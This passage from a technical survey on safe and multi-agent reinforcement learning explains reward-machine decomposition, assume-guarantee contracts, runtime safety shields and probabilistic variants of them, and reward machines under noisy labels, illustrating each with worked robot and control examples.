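If each robot sees only its own event, robot 1's machine reaches its final state after $r$ and robot 2's after $c$. Their composition accepts $c$ followed by $r$, so both robots can finish their subtasks even if the trolley crosses before the ramp is in place. Adding $r$ to robot 2's event set fixes this. Robot 2's projection is then the whole team machine, and the composition is bisimilar to the original. In the building, robot 1 therefore has to signal robot 2 when the ramp is in place.

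Physical constraints can make that message unnecessary for the proof. If the step is so high that no trolley can cross it without a ramp, $c$ can never come first. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* relaxes the condition for such cases. It combines the team machine with an automaton $C$ that describes known causal relations between events, does the same for the composition, and requires only that the two results be bisimilar. The ramp task passes this test if $C$ excludes crossings without a ramp. The guarantee then depends on $C$ being true, and could fail if a trolley had wheels large enough to cross the step without a ramp.

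Neary and colleagues also assume that the robots' movements don't affect each other:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Two robots that can block each other in a corridor violate this assumption, even if the machines recombine correctly. When the assumption holds, each robot can train alone, using only an abstract representation of its teammates. In a task where two robots must meet and then go to separate goals, this approach learned more than ten times faster than a centralised learner and about as fast as a hierarchical method. With ten robots it still learned quickly, but neither the hierarchical method nor independent Q-learning found a successful policy in the training time allowed.

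### From individual success to team success

Let $V_i$ be the probability that robot $i$ completes its subtask. Neary and colleagues derive bounds on the team's success from these numbers, and Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove analogous bounds for machines derived from a logical formula. For a task that the team has to complete,

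$$\max\Big\{0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i - (n-1)\Big\} \;\le\; V_{\text{team}} \;\le\; \min_i V_i.$$

The team fails only if at least one robot fails. If each of three robots succeeds with probability 0.95, the team fails with probability at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it succeeds with probability at least 0.85.

No better guarantee is possible if we know nothing about how the failures depend on each other. Suppose that in 15% of runs exactly one of the three robots, chosen at random, has a faulty battery. Each robot fails in 5% of runs and the team in 15%. If instead a power cut stops all three in 5% of runs, each robot still fails in 5%, but so does the team. Independent failures give $0.95^3$, or about 0.857, which is barely above the guarantee for three robots. For larger teams the difference matters:

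| Robots, each at 0.95 | Guaranteed team success | Team success if independent | Individual success needed to guarantee 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.998 |

In the theorem of Varricchione and colleagues, $V_i$ is the probability that robot $i$ succeeds while the whole team is acting. A solo test in which the teammates' signals always arrive on time does not measure $V_i$. For example, robot 2 may cross the step in 95% of solo tests, but it never crosses when robot 1 fails to lay the ramp. The theorem's bounds also require undiscounted rewards.

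### Finding the split automatically

In the approach described so far, an engineer has to write the team machine and choose the event sets. Varricchione and colleagues instead generate the machines from an abstract model of the environment and a formula. The model includes actions such as "press the green button" and a list of the facts each robot can observe. The formula specifies that the team can reach a goal while keeping some condition true, keep a condition true forever, or achieve something at the next step.

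The model checker MCMAS searches the abstract model for a joint strategy that satisfies the formula. The strategy must be uniform, meaning that each robot takes the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. The states along this strategy become the team machine. Merging the states that a robot can't tell apart gives that robot's individual machine. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the combined individual machines give the same rewards as the team machine on every sequence of events that the strategy can produce, so the method doesn't require a bisimilarity check. The theorem doesn't cover sequences that deviate from the strategy. The method also needs a "safe" abstraction, in which the robots have real policies that carry out every abstract step from every situation the abstract state covers.

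On the buttons task and the ten-robot meeting task, agents learned about as fast with the generated reward machines as with hand-written ones. With 25 robots, the agents needed a similar number of training steps, but MCMAS took 23 hours to find the strategy. In a continuous environment, two agents trained separately learned to catch moving targets in a given order, while a centrally trained pair never did. The central pair had no reward machine to track progress through the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the task.

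The generated machine allows only the strategy that the model checker found. In an office task, it required an agent to collect the mail before the coffee, while a hand-written machine allowed either order. If the coffee is closer, the fixed order takes longer. The formulas also can't express goals such as "deliver again and again", because they can't nest temporal operators.

Another approach is to try several splits during training, as in LOTaD, a method that Shah and colleagues proposed at the 2025 conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, used LOTaD as a baseline with ten candidate splits. LOTaD scores candidates by their size and by how evenly they distribute the work. A bandit algorithm then chooses among them, favouring those that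 have done well or that it has rarely tried. All robots share a policy that takes the current subtask as an input, so experience with one split can help with another. Training on several splits can reveal that a logically valid one is hard to learn, but the method cannot find a good split that is missing from the list.

### Training against an assumed neighbour

Robots that share a corridor affect each other's movements, so a robot's subtask has to include some assumption about its neighbours. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component ensures its guarantee provided its surroundings satisfy an explicit assumption. The proof for the whole system then has to show that the other components satisfy that assumption.

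*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses such contracts for training. Each component has its own specification $\varphi_i$, written as a finite automaton. A component doesn't know its neighbour's exact state, but it can see the neighbour's label and so work out the state of the neighbour's automaton. Finding the best policies with such limited information is undecidable for infinite horizons and NP-hard for fixed ones. To avoid this problem, Kazemi and colleagues train each component for the worst case, against an opponent that plays the neighbour and may do anything the neighbour's specification still permits.

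For two components, let $v^1_n(s_1,q_1,q_2)$ be the value to component 1 when $n$ steps remain, where $s_1$ is its own state and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the states of the two automata. The value is 1 once both automata accept, and 0 if no steps remain and they don't. Otherwise

$$v^1_{n+1}(s_1,q_1,q_2) = \min_{\ell}\;\max_{a_1}\;\min_{s_2 \text{ with label } \ell}\;\sum_{s_1'} P_1(s_1,a_1,s_2,s_1')\; v^1_n(s_1',q_1',q_2').$$

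The opponent first picks a permitted label $\ell$, component 1 sees it and chooses an action, and the opponent then picks the worst exact state with that label. An algorithm called minimax-Q learning can estimate these values from simulated steps. The main theorem gives a lower bound for the complete system:

$$\Pr(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) \;\ge\; v^1 \cdot v^2.$$

Multiplying the components' worst-case values is valid even though the components influence each other. Given both current states and both actions, the two next states are independent, so the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Replacing each factor with its worst case can only lower the result, and repeating this argument for every step proves the bound. The bound becomes weak for large networks. For example, if each of 16 components has a worst-case value of 0.99, the bound is about 0.85.

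Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three problems. Two robots on a 4 × 3 grid learned to swap places without colliding after ten minutes of training on a laptop. Sixteen rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at some point. Since all the rooms were alike, training one room between two neighbours gave a policy for all of them. Nine traffic lights had to keep every queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. The only information each light had about a neighbouring queue was whether it was under 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or longer.

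For the rooms and the traffic lights, Kazemi and colleagues trained neural networks and measured success in 1,000 simulations. As with ordinary Q-learning, the convergence guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, so these success rates are test results, not proven bounds. All the specifications concern finite traces, and they leave full LTL to future work.

### Promises that depend on each other

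Contracts between neighbours are often circular, with robot 1 relying on robot 2 and robot 2 relying on robot 1. Suppose each robot's contract is "if the other robot is always safe, this robot is always safe". If both crash at step 5, neither has violated its contract, because neither assumption was true. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the traffic lights have the same problem, because every contract is satisfied when every junction is congested from the start.

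Induction over time repairs this for safety. Let $S_i(t)$ mean that robot $i$ has been safe at every step up to $t$. The robots start safe, and each makes a promise about the next step only:

$$S_1(0) \wedge S_2(0), \qquad S_1(t) \wedge S_2(t) \Rightarrow S_1(t+1), \qquad S_1(t) \wedge S_2(t) \Rightarrow S_2(t+1).$$

If anything ever goes wrong, there is a first step at which it does. Up to then both robots were safe, so whichever robot fails at that step has broken its promise. If both keep their promises, both therefore stay safe forever. (If each promise can fail with probability one in a million per step, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 0.002, but over an endless run the bound says nothing.)

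The same argument doesn't work for liveness. Suppose two robots meet in a doorway and each promises to move eventually if the other does:

$$\mathbf{F}\,m_2 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,m_1, \qquad \mathbf{F}\,m_1 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,m_2.$$

Both agents can satisfy their conditional guarantees by standing still forever, because both assumptions are then false. Induction doesn't work here because there is no first step at which an "eventually" property fails.

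The same mistake can also come from dropping the deadline before taking the worst case. Kazemi and colleagues state a version of their bound without a deadline, in which each factor is the worst case over all neighbours that succeed at some time. Consider two robots in separate rooms, where each door opens once the other robot has left. At the first step, each door also has a 1% chance of opening by itself. In any run where one robot leaves, the other is certain to leave too, so both factors are 1, and so is the lower bound on the probability that both leave. The true probability is about 0.02, because neither robot ever leaves unless a door opens at the first step. The bound for a fixed number of steps remains correct, because the worst neighbour then leaves at the last moment, too late for the other robot to follow.

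One classical fix is to order the guarantees so that each relies only on earlier ones. For example, if robot 1 is guaranteed to move whatever happens, and robot 2 is guaranteed to move if robot 1 does, both will move. The engineer then has to find at least one robot that can move without help.

If no such robot exists, it may be enough to let the robots rely on each other only for safety, a restriction Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport used in their 1990s work on composing specifications. Robot 1 will eventually get through the doorway if robot 2 never blocks it, and vice versa. Never blocking the doorway is a safety property, so induction over time can prove it for both robots together. Both liveness guarantees then follow, because their assumptions have been proved.

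For repeating tasks, numbering the rounds also avoids circular reasoning. Robot 1 guarantees its first delivery unconditionally and its delivery $k+1$ once robot 2 has made delivery $k$. Robot 2 guarantees its delivery $k$ once robot 1 has made delivery $k$. The robots still depend on each other, but each guarantee relies only on an earlier delivery, so induction on $k$ shows that both deliver forever. Deadlines also avoid the circularity by turning liveness into safety, but robots whose wheels can slip will eventually miss one.

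### Indexed events and three-state automata

Klukas and Neary avoid circular promises by having the team work on one event at a time, so a subtask starts only after the events it depends on have happened. Their framework also removes the need to search for suitable event sets.

The running example, Chess-Maze, has three robots, a king, a knight and a rook, that move as in chess. They must stand on coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. The yellow plate has to be pressed twice, first by the knight, which alone can reach it by jumping over a wall, and later by the rook while the knight holds down the blue plate. If "yellow" is a single event, a robot's event set contains both presses or neither, so the rook has to keep track of a first press that doesn't concern it.

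Klukas and Neary therefore index each event by the state of the team automaton in which it occurs. An indexed event $\alpha_u$ labels exactly one transition, the one that leaves state $u$ on event $\alpha$. Each indexed event then gets a small automaton with three states:

- armed, if the team can still reach $u$ later;
- active, if the team is in $u$ now;
- resolved, if the team can no longer reach $u$.

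The automaton's event set contains $\alpha_u$ and every other indexed event that changes this status. In the ramp task, the automaton for $c$ starts armed, becomes active on $r$ and resolved on $c$. Its event set therefore includes $r$, so the construction supplies the message that was missing from the faulty split.

By the recomposition theorem, the parallel composition of all these automata is isomorphic to the team automaton. This is stronger than bisimilarity, because the reachable states and transitions match one to one. For the theorem to apply, the team automaton must be deterministic and have a single accepting end state that no transition leaves. Every state must be reachable from the start and have a path to the end state.

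The proof maps each team state to the list of statuses that the small automata have there. Every state except the last has an outgoing event that is active in no other state, so no two states have the same list. An event can occur in the composition only if its own automaton is active, which identifies the team's state exactly. The composition therefore cannot make a move that the team automaton lacks. The failure in the ramp example, where the trolley crossed first, was such a move.

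### Contracts without a named agent

A contract in this framework covers one or more indexed events. It sets a time limit and a required success probability for each event, and specifies how the team chooses the next one. As with the subtask specifications for a single agent, the probability must hold from the worst state in which the subtask can start. The contract doesn't specify which agent does the work, so one agent can replace another if it meets the same requirements and the assignment is physically possible (one agent can't hold down two plates at once, for example). If separate components satisfy their contracts and their assignments are compatible, together they satisfy the combined contract.

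The training algorithm extends the loop from the labyrinth experiments by also choosing a robot for each event. In every round, it picks the combination that needs the least improvement over the robots' current success rates to meet the team's target.

In Chess-Maze, each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and some squares contained lava that disabled a piece. The algorithm first planned to use the upper path. After about 940,000 training steps, the king had a success rate of 0.01 on the first yellow plate, which only the knight can reach, and 0.55 on the final move to the throne. The algorithm then switched to the lower path, where it reassigned two events to the knight and gave another to the rook to free the knight for a plate it had to hold. After 2.75 million steps, all six events on the chosen path had estimated success rates between 0.98 and 1, with a product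 of about 0.96.

Klukas and Neary report one training run and one demonstration, in which the team reached the throne. A single success rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 0.05. The example shows that the algorithm can find which piece suits which job, but it gives little evidence of how reliable the finished team is.

In their other experiments, Klukas and Neary trained five teams on each of three benchmarks (the buttons task, a similar one with four buttons, and a kitchen where two cooks prepare soup), using a different random seed for each team. Every team succeeded in all 50 of its final tests, which supports a success probability of at least 0.94 for that team with 95% confidence. The baselines, including LOTaD, were less consistent. In short timing tests, they also took about 7 to 11 times as long to train as the new method. Klukas and Neary caution that this difference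 may come partly from the learning algorithm, because the baselines trained neural networks while the new method used tables of estimates.

The success estimates have the same weakness as those in the single-agent labyrinth. Each is the share of 128 test episodes that succeeded from randomly sampled starting states, but the contracts require a bound for the worst starting state. Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified lower bounds.

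In the sequential design, only the robots assigned to the current event act, while the others follow an idle policy. Independent subtasks therefore can't run in parallel, and some episodes take longer than with the baselines. The theory also assumes that idle robots never interfere. This is true in Chess-Maze, where pieces can share a square and an idle piece can stay on a plate to keep a gate open, but a robot parked in a real corridor is an obstacle. An engineer would have to prove that every robot idles out of the way, or include the parked robots in the state given to the active robot's policy, which brings back some of the complexity that the split removed.

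## Enforcing safety while the agent runs

The methods described so far prove properties of a finished policy, so they don't protect an agent that is still learning. They also fail if the network is too large for a solver to analyse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) check the agent's actions instead of verifying its policy. An algorithm first computes the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. A component called a shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in these states.

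### A shield for four squares

Four squares lead to the stairwell. Squares 1 and 2, nearest the stairs, are on a wet slope, and squares 3 and 4 are on level floor. On the slope, a robot that tries to stay or move up may instead slide down one square. The table shows every possible next position.

| Square | Move down | Stay | Move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 or 1 | 3 or 1 |
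| 1 | stairs | 1 or stairs | 2 or stairs |

The algorithm starts with $W_0 = \{1,2,3,4\}$ and repeatedly removes squares where no action is safe:

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{for some action, every possible next square is in } W_k\}.$$

The algorithm removes square 1 first, because all three actions there might lead to the stairs. It removes square 2 next, because all three actions there might lead to square 1. Squares 3 and 4 remain, since the robot can stay in either of them forever. They form the winning region, a term from game theory that fits because the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent. A robot that starts there only needs to be stopped from moving down from square 3. A rule that only blocked moves onto the stairs would first apply in square 1, where no action is sure to avoid them.

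The calculation depends only on which moves are possible, so a slide with probability one in a million counts as much as one with probability one half. If the requirement depends on history, the algorithm runs on the product of the environment model and an automaton for the requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

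The shield provably enforces the safety requirement with as little interference as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. Both guarantees assume that the model includes everything the real environment can do.

### Training with a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. With a list, the agent in effect learns in an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, so the usual convergence theorems still apply if the agent can also observe the shield's state. Replacing unsafe actions also works for a policy that can't be retrained. But the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

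In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed. The shield took two seconds to compute, and this time doesn't depend on the size of the neural network. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface and when it must not, without changing the agent's performance.

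### Why a shield cannot enforce "eventually"

Every violation of "never on the stairs" has a last moment when a shield could have prevented it. There is no such moment for "eventually deliver a parcel", because the robot can always wait one more step and still deliver later. A shield that blocks only actions that make delivery impossible will therefore let the robot wait forever.

A stricter shield would also block policies that do deliver. For each $n$, the policy that waits $n$ steps and then delivers satisfies the requirement. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield which allows a set of policies also allows any policy whose every finite history could have come from one of them. Waiting forever is such a policy, because its first $n$ steps match those of the policy that waits $n$ steps. So no shield can allow all the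 delivering policies and block the one that never delivers. Absolute safety doesn't have this problem, because a run has no bad prefix if each of its prefixes could come from a safe policy.

A shield can also prevent the agent from meeting a liveness requirement. If the only way to desk B crosses the wet slope, the shield keeps the robot on squares 3 and 4 forever, and desk B never receives a parcel. The safety and liveness requirements conflict here, so the manager has to accept some risk or have the floor dried.

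In other cases the shield allows too much. If the robot enters a storeroom whose door locks behind it, it is safe from the stairs forever but can only stand still. An engineer can prevent this by also removing from the winning region every state from which the allowed actions can never lead to a delivery, and repeating both removals until nothing changes. Another delivery then always remains possible, but the robot may still postpone it forever. There are several ways to prevent that:

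- With a deadline, the shield can block waiting once the remaining time is only just enough for the trip, although this doesn't help a robot whose wheels can slip at every step.
- The policy can take every allowed action with at least some fixed probability. In a finite model, the robot then always has at least some fixed chance of delivering within a certain number of steps, so it delivers infinitely often with probability 1. The price is that some of its moves are random.
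- An engineer can treat the policy and the shield as one policy and prove liveness for the combination, for example with a Streett supermartingale.

### Allowing a limited risk

If every route carries some risk, the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields instead allow the agent to violate the requirement with limited probability. A common type, the δ-shield, compares the risk after an action with the lowest risk achievable from the current state and blocks the action if the ratio is too high.

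Heck and colleagues show that this does not enforce an overall limit. In a version of their example, the robot passes through three corridors. In each of the first two it can go slowly without risk or hurry with a 10% risk of a fall, and in the third the risk is always 10%. The total risk is 19% if the robot hurries once and 27.1% if it hurries twice, so a limit of 20% should let it hurry once but not twice. But in both corridors hurrying raises the risk of the remaining route from 10% to 19%, so a δ-shield allows it in both or in neither.

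A shield that remembers past risks can solve this example, but memory is not enough in general. In another example, a lift takes the robot to one of two floors, each with probability one half. On each floor the robot can choose a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a fall. The limit on the probability of a fall is 0.5, so a policy may take the shortcut on either floor but not on both. When the robot is on one floor, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done on the other. If it allows both shortcuts, it allows a policy that always leads to a fall, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

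They therefore propose shields that divide the risk in advance, for instance by allowing the shortcut on the first floor only. One version builds this division from experience. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it, then allows it in later episodes if the shield would still be safe with that choice added. The shield can be updated only at the end of an episode, because changing it earlier could let a robot on either floor take its shortcut, and a robot following the resulting policy would always fall.

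### Shields for unknown probabilities

A probabilistic shield needs transition probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with a range and requires safety even for the worst probabilities in these ranges. The requirement can be any LTL safety formula, which the agent may violate with probability at most $p$.

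The agent starts with a violation budget of $p$. Whenever it chooses an action, it also decides how much budget $v(s')$ it will have in each possible next state $s'$. (A state here also records the progress of the automaton.) If the current budget is $y$ and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible transition probabilities, the shield allows action $a$ only if

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; y.$$

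If the agent randomises, the average over its choices must meet this limit. Each $v(s')$ must also be at least $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the risk that remains from $s'$ under the safest policy and the worst-case probabilities.

In the lift example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, since $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.5$. It may then take the shortcut on the first floor but not on the second. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because the agent has to divide the risk before the lift moves, which gives this shield information that an ordinary one lacks. If the probability of reaching the first floor is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the first floor's budget can be at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the agent may take the shortcut there with at most that probability.

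Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement for all probabilities within the ranges, and that the agent always has an allowed choice. They also prove that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield gets almost as much reward, and exactly as much if $\beta$ is exact. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100. If $\beta$ is off by at most 0.001 and $p$ exceeds its starting value by 0.099, the loss in return is at most 2. The second theorem assumes that if the shield uses a simplified view of the environment, that view still determines the actual history.

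The ranges are estimated from samples and, with high confidence, all contain the true probabilities, so the safety guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that no fixed amount of data is enough to learn a safety requirement, because with too little data the ranges may be so wide that no shield exists.

Rare events are again hard to rule out. After 20,000 trials of an action without a fall, the 95% confidence range for the probability of a fall still extends to about 0.00018, so the shield could not allow the agent to repeat that action forever. The engineer therefore has to know which transitions are possible or, as before, assume a smallest transition probability. If that minimum is 0.001, about 3,700 trials with the same result show, with 95% confidence, that the action has no other outcome. For an office with 240 states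 and five actions, 95% confidence in all the ranges at once requires about 16,000 trials of each action in each state.

The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. A shield that used a single estimate of each probability often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when there were few samples. The robust shields met the threshold wherever there was enough data to build them, and as the samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield with full knowledge of the environment. The evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorem, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes and there were only three random seeds. Collecting the samples requires a simulator in which the agent can try dangerous actions without causing harm.

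### Learning the model while the shield is running

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent without such a simulator. The agent knows which transitions are possible and learns their probabilities during training. After every 1,000 episodes, the program computes new ranges for these probabilities and a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any others nearly as safe.

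At first, the shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show which actions are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of training steps when it explores. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield allowed one route, and in two of five environments it missed better routes.

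In the "gravity" environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, every step has a small cost, and falling in is unsafe. These results for the final policies are averages over 100 training runs:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, new shield every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
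| Adaptive, new shield every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, new shield every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The agent with the most frequent updates never fell in, but its costs exceeded the rewards it collected. No update interval was best in every environment.

Unlike the robust shield, this one doesn't limit the total risk of a run. It doesn't account for risks already taken or dangers beyond its horizon. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it chose the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it chose the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. In the gravity environment, extending the horizon from 100 to 200 steps lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 8.27 to 1.24.

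### One shield for each agent

A joint shield for a team runs into the exponential growth described in the previous section. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each agent from the variables that agent can observe. The shields don't need to communicate at runtime.

Their main example is a line of ten cars. The environment controls the front car, and each of the other nine has to stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. The upper limit turns progress into a safety property, because a car that stood still while the others drove off would violate the limit. Most cars can't guarantee this alone, because they can't rule out being hit from behind, and a car that is hit comes to a standstill and can no longer keep the required distance from the car ahead.

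Assume-guarantee reasoning with ordered guarantees, described in the previous section, solves this problem. The rearmost car's shield guarantees, without any assumption, that the car never hits the one in front. The next car's shield can rely on that guarantee, and so on to the front car. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the separate shields together keep the whole system safe.

With a maximum distance of 200 metres, the computation of a joint shield for three cars was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

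The second example is a chemical plant with ten production units that pass material to each other. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two can't guarantee on its own that it won't run empty, because its external supplier can't cover the highest demand. Requiring every unit not to run empty solved this, because each unit could then rely on the units that supply it. The shields took less than a second to compute, while a joint shield was infeasible to compute.

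The ordering of the agents also helps with training. Brorholt and colleagues train one agent at a time, starting with those whose situation doesn't depend on agents still to be trained. In the plant, agents trained this way had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for the best unshielded agents trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. In the line of cars, the best MAPPO policy had a lower cost than the shielded agents, 16,854 compared with 26,435, but only because its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

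An engineer still has to choose the guarantees and their order by hand. The method covers only absolute safety in models with finitely many states, so continuous quantities such as speeds and distances must first be divided into discrete steps.

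## When the proof holds and the system still fails

A model checker can correctly prove that the corridor policy never enters the stairwell, and the robot can still fall because one of the proof's assumptions is false. The proof assumes that the labels are right, but the map may mark the wrong square as "stairs". It assumes that the model covers the real environment, but a passing trolley may push the robot over the edge, a transition missing from the model. It assumes that the specification says what the manager meant, but the robot may roll into an open lift shaft, which the formula doesn't mention. It also assumes that the robot runs the verified policy, but a software update may have replaced that policy after the check.

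### One misread event

In the reward machine for one delivery, the label "at desk A" moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$. Suppose a filing cabinet is mislabelled as desk A, so the machine records a parcel that the robot doesn't have. The robot drives to desk B with an empty tray, and the machine outputs a reward of 1 and moves to "done". Later readings can't correct the mistake, because no transition leads back to $u_0$. If such misreadings occur independently with probability 0.001 per step, 39% of 500-step runs contain at least one.

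Over an infinite run, even a small sensor error rate can change whether the recorded trace satisfies a specification. If the sensor falsely reports a delivery with probability 0.001 per step, a robot that never moves has infinitely many recorded deliveries with probability 1. If it falsely reports "stairs" at the same rate, the recorded trace of the corridor policy violates $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$ with probability 1, even though the policy never goes near the stairs.

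An engineer can include the sensor in the proof. Each state of the model then contains the environment's state, the machine state computed from the sensor's labels, and the automaton state computed from the true labels. The policy acts on the machine state, and the specification applies to the automaton state. If the robot needs 12 steps to reach desk A and misreads the label at each step with probability 0.001, it completes the real task with probability $0.999^{12}$, or about 0.988, assuming nothing else goes wrong. But the proof now depends on the error rate being right, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of a camera that misreads the same cabinet on every trip.

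### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

A sensor that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in a third of its detections. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor detects coffee with probability 0.99 when it is there and stays silent with probability 0.99 when it is not. By Bayes' rule, a detection is genuine with probability

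$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore gives the policy a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. If $b_t(u)$ is the belief in state $u$ and $P(\sigma)$ is the probability of label $\sigma$ given the sensor readings, the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma:\;\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} P(\sigma)\, b_t(u).$$

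After one detection, the belief that the agent has collected coffee is about 0.65. If the agent then bumps into a wall twice and gets the same reading each time, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. The formula treats each reading as a separate chance that the event has occurred, even though the agent has not moved and may have learned nothing new.

Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. It samples ten definite traces from each uncertain one, and a logic-based learner looks for a small machine that explains most of them. Frequent traces carry more weight, so the learner can ignore rare ones that probably come from sensor errors. When the beliefs at the end of episodes no longer match the actual outcomes, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

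In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, and a detection was genuine with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. Agents learned to fetch coffee at all three levels about as well as with a correct hand-written machine, though more slowly. They also learned a task with continuous states, in which they had to touch four moving balls in a given order. When they had to visit four places in order, they succeeded at 1 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8 because of one particularly difficult set of runs. An earlier method that assumes every label is correct solved this task with perfect sensors but failed to converge with noisy ones.

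When each detection had a 0.8 probability of being genuine, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, less well on four and drastically worse on five. At this level, five detections are all genuine only 33% of the time, so the learner gets few clean examples. Performance also fell short when Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, even for agents that had the correct reward machine. This setup is closer to that of a real robot, whose labels usually come from trained classifiers.

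In one test with noise on every sensor, the learned reward machine outperformed the correct one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections add up until the program treats the task as finished and ends the episode early. With the learned machine, they add up more slowly. The machine that gives the best training results may therefore be the wrong specification.

Prob-IRM still needs one perfect signal of when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, such as confirmation from a person. It can also leave out a necessary event. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns a reward machine that rewards reaching the office but leaves out the coffee. That reward machine is correct in this building but not in one with a second entrance. In theory, Prob-IRM can also switch between two wrong reward machines forever, although Parac and colleagues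 consider this unlikely in practice because each switch needs exponentially more data.

### Labels learned from rewards

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) starts with a correct machine but no labelling function. A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible symbols for each observation, and the machine turns these into predicted rewards. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the rewards the agent receives. The agents saw either their coordinates or an image of a small grid inspired by the video game *Minecraft*, and they received almost as much reward as agents given the true labels. Training needed a reward for each stage of progress, because a single reward at the end gives too little information about the earlier symbols.

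A network can predict every reward correctly and still have the wrong labels. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, while gems and empty squares don't count. A network that swaps "pickaxe" and "lava" still predicts the correct reward on every possible run, so no amount of data can reveal the mistake. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to map the five symbols to one another, and 24 of them, including the correct one, predict every reward correctly in this task.

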